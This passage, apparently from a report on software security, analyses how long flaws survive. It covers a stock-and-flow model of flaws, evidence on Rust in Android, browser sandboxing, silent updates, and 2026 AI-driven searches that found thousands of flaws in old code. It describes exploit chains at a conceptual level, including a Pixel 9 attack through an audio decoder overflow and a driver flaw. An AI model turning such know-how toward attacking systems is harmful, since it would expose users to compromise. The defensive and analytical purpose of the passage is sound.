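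Four major versions of OpenSSL, released between 2005 and 2015, added about 80,000 lines of code and 98 flaws that people later found, or slightly more than one per thousand lines. This rate is a minimum because it excludes flaws that nobody has found yet.

A much larger study, *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025), appears to show that flaws are lasting longer. It covers 31,267 reports from 2017 to January 2025 on open-source packages in ten programming languages. Average lifetimes ranged from 847 days for Rust packages to 1,473 days for Ruby packages. Across all the platforms for which it dated flaws, the average rose by about 85 percent over the period, from 1,056 to 1,956 days. Akhavani and colleagues take this as a sign that security may be declining.

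That inference is doubtful. The average age of flaws at repair tends to rise as packages grow older, even if nothing else changes, because a five-year-old package can't contain a ten-year-old flaw. The average also rises when people search neglected code and fix old flaws, which is an improvement. The figures do show that many flaws survived for years in code that anyone could read.

Flaws can also remain secret long after someone has found them. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) reports that the RAND Corporation's 2017 study of privately held zero-days put their average lifespan at 6.9 years and the median time to develop a working exploit at 22 days. Lifespan here means how long a flaw that someone already knows about stays hidden from everyone else. An attacker could thus spend about three weeks building a tool that might remain useful for years. Because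 the owners of such flaws try to keep them secret, the lifespan figure is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary flaws come to light, but it does suggest that independent rediscovery was slow.

### A model of the stock of flaws

A simple equation helps to make sense of these results. Let *N*(*t*) be the stock of flaws at the start of year *t*, *r* the share of them that people find and fix each year, and *a* the number of new flaws that programmers add. Then

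*N*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *r*)*N*(*t*) + *a*.

The stock stops changing when the number of flaws fixed, *rN*, equals the number added, *a*. It therefore settles at *a*/*r*.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Each year, people find a tenth of them, developers fix those 100, and programmers add 100 more, so the total stays at 1,000. The total can fall if programmers write better code, so that the number of flaws added each year (*a*) drops to 20, or if searchers become more effective, so that the share found each year (*r*) rises to 0.5. Either change moves the total toward 200, but the second does so much faster because half of the existing flaws are removed each year instead of a tenth.

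| Years after the change | Stock if *a* falls to 20 | Found in the following year | Stock if *r* rises to 0.5 | Found in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 920 | 92 | 600 | 300 |
| 5 | 672 | 67 | 225 | 113 |
| 10 | 479 | 48 | 201 | 100 |
| 20 | 297 | 30 | 200 | 100 |

If code improves but the rate of search stays the same, a tenth of the gap closes each year, so closing half of it takes about 6.6 years. Better search closes half of the gap in the first year. Android is the best-known example of a falling inflow of new flaws, and the AI searches of 2026 in effect suddenly raised *r*, the rate of search.

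The table also shows that the number of reports is a poor measure of how many flaws remain. When search improves, reports jump to 500 and then return to the original 100 a year, although the stock of flaws is only a fifth of what it was. A flat line like the Apache web server's is therefore consistent with either a large stock that people search slowly or a small one that they search quickly.

Lifetimes help distinguish these cases because a flaw lasts 1/*r* years on average. The median lifetime of 2.6 years for flaws in OpenBSD corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23, and the 4.18 years for cryptographic libraries to about 0.15. Both are probably too high, because the lifetimes exclude undiscovered flaws. A reasonable guess is that *r* was between 0.1 and 0.2 for well-studied software before 2026. Even if programmers had stopped adding flaws, half of the existing ones would then have remained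 after three to seven years.

The number of flaws present at any one time is roughly the number added each year multiplied by their average lifetime. The four versions of OpenSSL, one of the most important libraries on the internet, introduced about eight to ten flaws a year that people later found. Flaws in the library lasted about six years on average, so some 50 to 60 such flaws would have been present at any one time.

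The model's main simplification is that every flaw is equally easy to find. In reality, people find the obvious ones first, so *r* falls as the stock shrinks, and the last flaws may persist for decades. Rescorla similarly suggested that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large remainder hardly shrinks. The model also counts only flaws in the current version of a program, but many people run older versions.

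### Are flaws sparse or dense?

People have long disputed whether it is worth fixing flaws one at a time. As Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos summarise it, the security researcher Dan Geer held that each repair makes people noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but that one more repair is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense. In the model, flaws are dense when the stock is so large that a year's work removes almost none of it, as in the extreme case of Anderson's hypothetical program with a million bugs.

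Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos claim to have settled the dispute with a proof that flaws are infinite. Their proof is a 622-line program in C, which they call the Vulnerability Factory, and it works as follows:

1. The program starts with eleven deliberate flaws, each of a familiar type.
2. Each time it runs, it reads a number *n* from a counter, writes a new module with five more flaws, and adds one to the counter. The details of the flaws depend on *n*. For example, one block of memory is 16 + *n* bytes long.
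3. Under the counting rules of the CVE list, flaws in separate components that developers can fix independently get separate entries, so each of the five is a new vulnerability.
4. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* vulnerabilities, which exceeds any limit if *k* is large enough.

Since one program can produce infinitely many flaws, the set of all flaws in all possible software is infinite too.

This works mathematically, at least for an idealised computer whose counter never runs out, though the C version would stop at about 10.7 billion flaws. But it has little bearing on Geer's question, which was about the software that people use. The factory has a finite number of flaws after any given run, and its total grows without limit only because it keeps writing faulty code, which in the model's terms is a permanent inflow. An ordinary browser or operating system does not add a new faulty component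 to itself each time it starts. All possible software would contain infinitely many flaws even if every existing program were perfect, because someone could always write another faulty program.

Whether the number of flaws is infinite also depends on how one counts them. All the generated flaws come from five templates, so correcting those templates would prevent every later flaw. An endless list of CVE entries therefore corresponds to five repairs. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that the flaws share a cause, and reply that the CVE rules distinguish them by component. That is a fair answer about the catalogue, but someone deciding whether repairs are worthwhile cares how much work it takes to remove the flaws.

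They also anticipate the objection that a machine built to produce flaws is not evidence about accidental ones, and answer that a flaw's origin doesn't affect the count. This is true, but with this answer they concede that the proof is only about counting. They also state that it may still be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program.

Another argument for density comes from the theory of computation. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite Spring and Illari, who used results such as Rice's theorem to argue that undiscovered flaws are practically unlimited. Rice's theorem implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way, so a perfect, universal flaw detector is impossible. Researchers can still prove that a particular program is free of one type of flaw, and they have done so for some critical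 software.

The better evidence that flaws are dense is statistical. Reports of flaws in Debian 7 kept rising, and searchers found 78 old flaws in PHP within two years of a new version's launch. We would expect this if the code contained a very large number of undiscovered flaws, but it would also fit a smaller number of flaws and a growing number of searchers.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos complain that the profession celebrates people who find individual vulnerabilities instead of those who eliminate whole classes of them. Anderson had also argued for eliminating whole classes. That argument is strong enough even if the stock of vulnerabilities is finite, as long as searchers find only 10 or 20 percent of it each year.

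## Memory-safe languages, sandboxing and automatic updates: before-and-after evidence

Finding and fixing flaws one at a time was slow before 2026, so much of the improvement in phone and browser security probably came from changes that work without anyone finding a particular flaw. Researchers have measured the effects of three such changes. Memory-safe languages stop programmers from adding a large class of flaws, sandboxes limit what an attacker gains from a flaw, and automatic updates shorten the time people remain exposed to a flaw after the vendor has fixed it. Most of the measurements come from Google, which makes Android and Chrome and has an interest in showing that they are secure.

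### How a buffer overflow works, and what stops it

Suppose a C program sets aside eight bytes of memory for a user's name, and the next byte records whether that user is an administrator (1) or not (0).

| What the user enters | Bytes 1 to 8 | Byte 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | empty | 0 |
| "Anna" | Anna | 0 |
| Eight letters, then a byte with the value 1 | the eight letters | 1 |

C does not record the block's length, so a copying routine that doesn't check the length keeps writing until the input ends. Anyone who enters nine bytes can become an administrator. In real attacks, the neighbouring memory often holds the address of the instructions the program will run next, and an attacker who overwrites this address can make the program run other code.

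In a memory-safe language, the program checks each position against the block's length before writing there. An attempt to write a ninth byte stops the program with an error. The programmer's mistake remains, and a malicious user can exploit it to crash the program, but not to take it over.

Length checks do not stop every memory error. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, analysed 912 serious security bugs from 2015 onwards and found that about 70 percent were memory errors. Half of those were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, when the block may already contain an attacker's data. The programming language Rust, which can replace C and C++ in operating systems, prevents this with rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data, and its compiler refuses to build a program that breaks them.

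Operating systems sometimes have to do things that the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. Rust therefore lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe". *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) explains that the compiler cannot guarantee memory safety in those sections.

Memory errors matter because attackers rely on them. Google (2024) estimated that these errors account for 75 percent of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits.

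### Android's figures

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Google (2022) reported early results based on the flaws listed in Android's security bulletins, and extended the series in 2024. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other flaws (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
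| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |

In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time, according to Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*.

The share of flaws that involve memory safety exaggerates the improvement, because it also falls when people report more flaws of other kinds. Between 2019 and 2022, the annual number of memory-safety flaws fell by 138, while the number of other flaws rose by about 80. Google described the total as fairly steady at around 20 a month. The number of memory-safety flaws is therefore better evidence than the share. That number fell by more than four-fifths in five years, despite a small rise in 2023.

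The total has since gone up. CyberScoop's *Google addresses actively exploited Qualcomm zero-day* (2026) gives monthly counts that add up to 235 fixes in Android's bulletins for the second half of 2025, although two of those months had none. The March 2026 update had 129, the most in any month since April 2018, and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than 200 for November. These counts include components from chip makers, so they may not match Google's own series. But a fifth of 235 is 47, so even at just under 20 percent of the total in 2025, memory-safety flaws may have outnumbered the 36 projected for 2024. More fixes may also mean that more people were searching, or that they had better tools.

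If milder flaws replace memory-safety flaws, a phone can become considerably safer even when the total number of vulnerabilities stays the same. In 2022, memory-safety flaws were only 36 percent of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins, but they were 86 percent of the critical ones and 89 percent of the remotely exploitable ones. Google explains that a typical flaw in Android's Java code exposes one kind of information, and usually only to an app already on the phone. A memory-safety flaw can give an attacker everything the affected program can reach.

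### Why it can be enough to write new code safely

Google left most of Android's old C and C++ code unchanged apart from bug fixes, and even in the 2022 release only 21 percent of the new low-level code was in Rust. It seems odd that memory-safety flaws fell so quickly while most of the unsafe code remained.

Google's explanation is that old flaws decay. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, and its chance of discovery is the same every year, then the fraction left after *t* years is

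e<sup>−*t*/λ</sup>.

In Android and Chromium, λ, the average lifetime of a flaw, was about 2.5 years. After five years, e<sup>−2</sup>, or 13.5 percent, of the original flaws remain, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Google also gives a more cautious ratio of 3.4, which corresponds to a λ of about 4.1 years and is based on lifetimes that Alexopoulos and others measured in open-source programs. Either way, most memory-safety flaws at any moment are in recent code, and the number drops quickly once programmers stop adding more, because existing flaws continue to be fixed.

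Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years, with new work moving to safe languages over ten years. By the end, the codebase had more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory-safety flaws, because most of the unsafe code was old.

The formula can also test whether the switch explains Android's record. If Android had stopped adding memory-safety flaws in 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 30 by 2024 with a λ of 2.5, or to about 66 with a λ of 4.1. The projected count for 2024 was 36. But Android had not stopped, since almost four-fifths of the new low-level code in its 2022 release was still in C or C++, so the count fell faster than the change of language can easily explain.

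Google acknowledges that the decline was steeper than in its simulation and suggests that other work may have helped. During the same years, it gave Android an attack-resistant memory allocator (the component that hands out blocks of memory), put error detectors on users' phones, and expanded fuzzing. Google argued in 2022 that these tools could not explain most of the change, because other projects had adopted them without a similar shift. The argument is reasonable, but it can't be tested directly because no version of Android got the tools without also moving away from C++.

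A more serious doubt is whether the number of flaws in old code was really falling. Google could measure the lifetimes only of flaws that somebody had found, and reports about old code may decline because people stop looking there. Android's record is good evidence that programmers were adding fewer memory-safety flaws, but weaker evidence that fewer remained in the old code.

### A thousandfold difference in density

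Counting flaws per line of code avoids some of these problems. By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. It was a buffer overflow in an image library, and they fixed it before release. Vander Stoep puts the density at 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++, and describes the reduction as more than a thousandfold. (The two figures actually give a ratio of 5,000.)

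An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but the gap is too wide for that uncertainty to explain. Even if the expected number were five or six, which is about the most that would make finding only one plausible, the density in Rust would be some 900 times lower than in C and C++.

The Rust code is also younger. Android had only 1.5 million lines of it at the end of 2022, so people have had less than three years to find the flaws in most of it. If flaws take 2.5 years on average to be found, between a third and a little over half of them are known after one or two years. Correcting for this would double or triple the estimate for Rust. The C and C++ figure may also be somewhat high for Android as a whole, because Google's earlier post gave a similar density for "many" components and named media, Bluetooth and NFC, which handle complicated data from outside the phone. No plausible correction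 of this kind comes close to explaining a thousandfold difference.

Unsafe sections make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If they had as many memory-safety flaws per line as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200. Vander Stoep suggests that they contain far fewer because the compiler still makes most of its checks there, and because programmers keep these sections small and review them carefully.

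Evidence from outside Google shows a smaller difference in the same direction. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, analysed 61,444 bugs that Google's public fuzzing service had found in 559 open-source projects. The service found bugs about as often in Rust projects as in C and C++ projects, but fewer than 10 percent of the Rust bugs were security vulnerabilities, against roughly 23 percent in C and C++. We would expect this if Rust programmers make about as many mistakes as others, but more of their mistakes end in a harmless crash. The vulnerabilities that did occur in Rust were mostly severe.

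A drop from 23 percent to under 10 is much smaller than a thousandfold reduction, partly because the two studies measure different things. Shirai and colleagues counted vulnerabilities of every kind as a share of bugs, whereas Vander Stoep counted memory-safety flaws per line. Shirai's study also covered only 35 Rust projects. Volunteers have catalogued more than 900 vulnerabilities in publicly available Rust code, and *RustMizan* (2026) reports that memory and concurrency problems make up almost two-thirds of the reported issues in Rust programs. Concurrency problems arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. The quality of the programmers may matter too. Android's results come from a company that trains its programmers and reviews unsafe sections with particular care, so others who adopt Rust may gain less.

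### Safer code that was also cheaper to work on

Security measures usually have drawbacks, such as slower programs or delayed features, but Vander Stoep reports that Rust saved Android's developers work. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers withdrew accepted Rust code only about a quarter as often as C++ code. These withdrawals, called rollbacks, interrupt other teams.

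Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, written by Google's Android developers, many of whom used both languages. But nobody assigned the languages at random. Rust changes may more often be in new components, which are easier to work on than twenty-year-old C++, and programmers who volunteer to learn a new language may be better than average. The savings due to Rust itself could therefore be smaller.

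If even part of the saving is real, a vendor has a selfish reason to adopt Rust, even if it bears little of the harm from flaws in its software. The saving took time to appear. Android had already supported Rust for several years when Rust's advantage in review time grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep attributes to the team's growing experience. A company that judged Rust only on its first year of use might have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

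### How a sandbox forces attackers to use chains

Sandboxing is for the flaws that remain. Early browsers ran as a single program with all of the user's privileges, so one flaw in the code that displayed a web page could let an attacker read the user's files or install spyware. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe how Chrome divided the work between two kinds of process, which are running programs that the operating system keeps apart:

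- The rendering engine reads the web page, decodes its images and runs its scripts. This is complicated work on untrusted data, so it takes place in a sandbox with no direct access to the user's files.
- The browser kernel handles files, passwords and the network. It accepts only a limited set of requests from the rendering engine.

For example, many websites have a small icon that appears beside the page's title. The browser kernel downloads the icon and passes it to a rendering engine, which decodes it in the sandbox and sends back a plain grid of pixels. If a malicious icon exploits a flaw in the decoder, the attacker controls only the rendering engine. To reach the user's files, the attacker needs an exploit chain that also uses a flaw in the browser kernel or the operating system.

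Barth and colleagues estimated the sandbox's benefit by examining a year of published vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari and working out what each would have allowed in a browser built like Chrome. The sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code, or 70 percent. Most of the flaws that would have been in the browser kernel came from passing unchecked requests to the operating system, and more sandboxing would not have helped with those.

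This was a thought experiment by the system's designers. It assumes that attackers would have kept using the same flaws, but they would have looked harder for flaws outside the sandbox. The early design also had large gaps. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default so that existing websites would keep working, and an attacker who controlled the rendering engine could still read the user's passwords and act on any website in the user's name.

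A later project, Site Isolation, closed much of that last gap by putting different websites in separate processes. According to Google (2022), before 2015 attackers needed only one flaw to steal a user's secrets from other websites. Once the project was largely complete, one flaw was "almost never sufficient" to do serious harm. Google made this point while explaining why the number of Chrome flaws known to be exploited had risen. If each attack requires two flaws instead of one, that number can double without any increase in attacks.

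Sandboxing is limited by the memory that each process uses. On a phone, extra processes cause the system to shut down other apps and tabs. Chromium's developers wrote that isolation had kept them "just" ahead of attackers, but that they were reaching its limits. The code that handles network traffic, for instance, still served many websites from one process. They concluded that preventing memory errors would take fewer resources than adding more isolation, and Chromium has since begun to use Rust in the privileged part of the browser.

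However, memory safety will not prevent every sandbox escape. In *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, Gough describes real attackers who escaped Chrome's sandbox on Windows through two logic bugs, which are errors in a program's logic rather than in how it uses memory.

### Two flaws and a Pixel phone

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, tested how well these defences work on a modern phone. Software makers and other researchers had questioned whether anyone but the best-resourced attackers could still break into an Android phone without some action by its owner. In response, Project Zero (2026) built such an attack on Google's Pixel 9.

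The attack started with an audio message. Google's messaging app transcribes these automatically, so the phone decodes the sound before the owner opens the message. One of the decoders, made by Dolby, calculated how much memory it needed by rounding up to a multiple of eight. If the number was close to the largest the processor could represent, rounding up pushed it past the limit and back to nearly zero. The decoder then reserved a tiny block of memory and wrote data past its end.

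This gave the researchers control of a sandboxed process. From there they could reach a driver, software that operates one of the phone's chips. A second flaw, in the driver, was all they needed to take over the kernel, the core of the operating system, and with it the phone.

Project Zero reports that Ivan Fratric found the decoder flaw in less than two days and Seth Jenkins found the driver flaw in less than one. These times exclude about three weeks spent preparing to study the decoder and four weeks spent building a tool to analyse drivers, though much of that work can be reused. Turning the flaws into working exploits took about eight person-weeks for the decoder and three for a basic version of the driver exploit, an amount of work that a well-funded attacker could easily pay for.

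Some of the Pixel 9's defences were not working. It lacked a filter, present on other Android phones, that should have restricted the decoder's requests to the operating system. Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least a month to an attacker's work. Another defence places the kernel at an unpredictable location in memory, but a problem known since 2016 made it ineffective on Pixels. Fixing that problem would have added about six weeks to the attacker's work. A list of a product's security features can therefore mislead readers about how hard the product is to attack.

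The sandbox had also made each flaw look less urgent. Android rated the decoder flaw as moderate because the decoder ran with restricted privileges. It first rated the driver flaw as moderate too, because an attacker could reach it only after breaking into something else. Each rating made sense if the other layer of protection worked, but together they left a route into the phone open for months. Samsung rated the same decoder flaw as critical, and Android has since changed its rules to rate flaws of this type as critical too.

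Apple's devices contain the same Dolby decoder, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Apple compiled its version with an option that adds length checks to C code, and Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. The source code had the same mistake on both platforms, but the checks kept Apple's decoder from writing past the end of the block, and adding them did not require rewriting the decoder in Rust.

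Jenkins later tried to adapt the attack to the Pixel 10. Project Zero (2026) reports that this phone did not have the vulnerable driver but had a new one from the same developers. Jenkins and a colleague, Jann Horn, examined the new driver for two hours and found a flaw that gave complete control of the kernel with five lines of code. This was five months after the report on the earlier driver, which Jenkins had hoped would prompt the developers to check their other work. Google's handling of reports had improved, though. Google rated the new flaw high severity and fixed it in 71 days, making it the first Android driver flaw reported by Jenkins to be patched within 90 days.

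Project Zero's work shows how secure one line of phones was in 2025, but it is little evidence of a trend. The team did not repeat the exercise on a phone from 2012, which it might have broken into in an afternoon. Its members are also among the best in the world at breaking into phones, so a typical criminal would need longer. But Google's analysts have found attackers using 16 different Android driver flaws since 2023, so this weakness matters to more than experts. Drivers are mostly C code that runs outside any sandbox, and Google's progress with new Rust code does little to make existing drivers safer until somebody replaces them.

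### Silent updates

To update, a device must detect a new version, download it, install it and start running it. Some users drop out at each step that needs their help. If all four steps need it and 80 percent of the users who reach each step complete it, only 41 percent end up protected.

A silent update removes nearly all the decisions users make when updating software. In 2009 Chrome checked for new versions every five hours, even when the browser was closed, and downloaded and installed them in the background. Users could not turn this off, and the new version took effect the next time they restarted the browser. Firefox also downloaded updates automatically but asked for permission to install them. Safari relied on the general update service of Apple's operating system. Opera checked once a week and sent users to its website, where they had to reinstall the browser, typically making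 about ten choices.

Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, used these differences to measure how much the update method matters. Browsers report their version number when they request a page, so the researchers used Google's web server logs to see how many of each browser's daily users had the newest version. They followed the four latest releases of each browser for three weeks.

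| Browser | How it updated | Best share on the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently | 97% |
| Firefox | One click | 85% |
| Safari | Through the operating system | 53% |
| Opera | Manual reinstallation | 24% |

Firefox users updated faster than Chrome users for about the first five days, probably because Firefox prompted them to restart the browser, whereas Chrome gave no hint that a new version was waiting. Safari users updated more slowly once Apple began to require a recent version of its operating system, and only 33 percent of them had the newest Safari after three weeks.

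The comparison favours Chrome in some ways. Duebendorfer worked for Google, and Chrome had been available for only a few months, so its users were probably keener on new software than most people. The researchers compared users only within the same major version, so people still using Firefox 2 did not count as out of date, and the true share of outdated browsers was higher. They also left out Internet Explorer, the most widely used browser at the time, because it did not report its version precisely enough.

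Still, a gap of 97 to 24 percent is hard to explain by differences between users. Schneier on Security's *Worldwide Browser Patch Rates* (2009) quotes an earlier study of Firefox and Opera in 2007, which concluded that the design and default settings of the update mechanism largely determined how many people were up to date. At most 80 percent of Firefox users and 46 percent of Opera users had the newest version on any day that year.

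People who wrote to Duebendorfer and Frei about why they did not update gave sensible reasons. Updates interrupted their work, sometimes during a presentation, and occasionally broke something or changed an interface they liked. Silent updating removes the interruption but also the choice, so users have to trust the vendor not to send them something worse.

### Where updates still arrive late

Silent updates speed up delivery only once the vendor has a fix ready. Chrome's developers have also shortened the stage before that. According to the news site Android Police, Google once took up to 35 days to get a fix to Chrome's users, and later took about 18 days on average.

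Phones are slower because more companies are involved. The history of the Dolby flaw on the Pixel 9 gives a recent measure of the delay:

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Dolby | 0 |
| 8 October 2025 | The Pixel team receives the repaired decoder | 104 |
| 15 October 2025 | Project Zero publishes the flaw | 111 |
| 12 November 2025 | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to ship the repair | 139 |
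| 5 January 2026 | Google ships it for the Pixel | 193 |

Google's own phones remained vulnerable to a flaw for 82 days after it became public, whereas Chrome's users had waited less than a week for the WebP repair. Dolby had played down the danger in its notice to manufacturers, which Project Zero thinks probably contributed to the longer delay.

Even in January 2026, the fix had not reached everyone. Phone makers adapt Android to their own hardware and release patches on their own schedules, mobile networks may have to approve them, and some manufacturers provide security updates late or never. Google can bypass manufacturers and networks by updating certain parts of Android through its app store, but it can't update the Dolby decoder this way because the decoder isn't part of Android itself.

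Equipment that people must patch by hand is in a worse position. The owner of an old home router, for example, may have to learn that an update exists, find the right file and load it through a settings page. Businesses often delay patches so they can test them first and install them on a fixed schedule. In 2009, at least 76 percent of Opera users were still running an older version of the browser three weeks after a release. This is probably the best available guide to what happens when updating depends on the user's effort. The figure for routers may well be higher, since Opera at least told its users when a new version was available.

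## What AI searches of old code found in 2026

Before 2026, counts of reported flaws could not show how many remained in well-examined programs. Then AI models became far better at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models found under 20 percent at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Much of the code they then searched had been under market pressure for decades, so 2026 works as a natural experiment. The flaws they found are part of what that pressure had left.

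These searches are imperfect evidence about markets because people began paying more attention to old code just as their tools improved, and the AI companies that ran the best-known searches had a commercial interest in striking results. Volunteers or non-profit groups maintain several of the programs, so flaws in them are evidence of what companies tolerated in software they depend on, which may differ from what they tolerate in software they sell.

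### Flaws up to 27 years old

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. The company withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that let selected organisations use the model for defence. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

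*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the searches worked. The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once on different files, and another copy threw out the trivial findings.

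Three of the flaws that Anthropic publicised had survived for a very long time:

| Program | Age of the flaw | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, the security-minded operating system | 27 years | Anyone could crash a machine over the network |
| FreeBSD, a related operating system | 17 years | Someone on the network could take over a machine |
| FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video | 16 years | A malicious video could crash the program |

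The OpenBSD flaw dates from 1998, when a feature for resending lost data was added. It required two mistakes, one harmless alone and the other apparently unreachable. The FFmpeg flaw began as a harmless shortcut in 2003 and became a vulnerability when someone reorganised the code in 2010. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem, much as fuzzing had missed the WebP flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to do more with the FFmpeg flaw than cause a crash.

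The FreeBSD flaw led to an argument about credit. The security blog flyingpenguin pointed out that FreeBSD had published its fix on 26 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and had credited Carlini "using Claude" without naming a model. The blog's later post, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, accepted that Mythos had found the flaw but added that the company AISLE had tested eight freely downloadable models and all of them had detected it. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than searching an operating system for it. Still, the result suggests that the flaw survived partly through lack of attention, and that a weaker tool might have found it if anyone had pointed it at the right code.

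One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is also about what earlier statistics would lead us to expect, even in a project that was steadily running out of original flaws. By Ozment and Schechter's figures, half of the remaining original flaws came to light about every 4.5 years. After 27 years, or six such periods, about two of the original 129 would be left. The same search, a thousand runs costing under $20,000 in total, produced several dozen other findings in OpenBSD. These are better evidence of a large remaining stock of flaws, though some may be recent or minor.

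Mythos also found a memory error in a program that cloud providers use to keep their customers' virtual machines apart. The program was written in a memory-safe language, but the error was in an unsafe operation.

### Firefox, Windows and Linux

Firefox allows a better comparison, because two models searched much the same code within a few months. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mythos then led to 271 in Firefox 150. The earlier model therefore found at most 8 percent of the flaws the two found (22 of 293). Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the second search led to about twelve times as many fixes, so the first result was a poor measure of how many flaws remained.

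These flaws had survived in Firefox even though Mozilla had adopted most of the known defences. It fuzzed the code, ran each website in its own sandbox, helped to develop Rust, and employed a team to attack the browser. Mozilla wrote that a single bug of this kind would have been cause for alarm in 2025.

The evidence is thinner for commercial software, since outsiders usually can't see the code or learn who found a flaw. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, posted a count as gregkh showing 843 CVE entries for Microsoft in the whole first half of the year. He complained that other vendors report only the flaws they feel like reporting, so the jump at Microsoft may partly reflect fuller disclosure. *Bugmageddon?* also mentions critical flaws in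 PHP in October and a serious one in Java in November. Those are the two languages in which Alexopoulos and colleagues had found that most newly reported flaws were old.

The Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, has more than 40 million lines of code. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* reports that the number of CVE entries fixed in each release was about 500 for much of the 6.x series, passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2, and was approaching 2,000 by September. Many of the new entries were minor flaws in obscure drivers.

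The kernel team's habits inflate these numbers. Jericho (2026) explains in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* that the team gives CVE numbers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". But the team already did this in 2025, so the practice explains the high count but not its rapid growth since then.

OpenAI's project in October avoided most of this uncertainty because it counted only flaws with proven consequences. *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AI agents selected the 7 percent of the Linux kernel that mattered most for security and that ordinary users could reach. Other agents examined this code and produced 2,308 leads within 12 hours. Further agents reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated machines, and the final count was 948 distinct flaws that let someone with an ordinary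 account take complete control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* adds that the system wrote a patch for each one.

By then, kernel developers had spent most of a year fixing flaws that other AI searches had found. In the autumn, 948 serious flaws still remained in a fourteenth of the code, so the total was still large. It can't be estimated by multiplying by fourteen, because the agents had deliberately chosen the code where such flaws matter.

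### What the count of 100,000 includes

The security company VulnCheck's count of CVE entries for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, notes that another tracker, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Most of the acceleration came late in the year. Zero Day Clock, which also tracks the list, had counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months. The monthly rates below are calculated from these totals and are approximate, since the trackers count slightly differently.

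| Period | New CVE entries per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 |
| January to August 2026 | 7,200 |
| September to mid-November 2026 | 16,000 |

Some of this growth is unrelated to better searching. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that issuers were clearing backlogs, that the code-hosting site GitHub was publishing more advisories, and that there was more software. One new program, the AI assistant OpenClaw, had 495 entries in the first half of the year, more than Oracle or Adobe.

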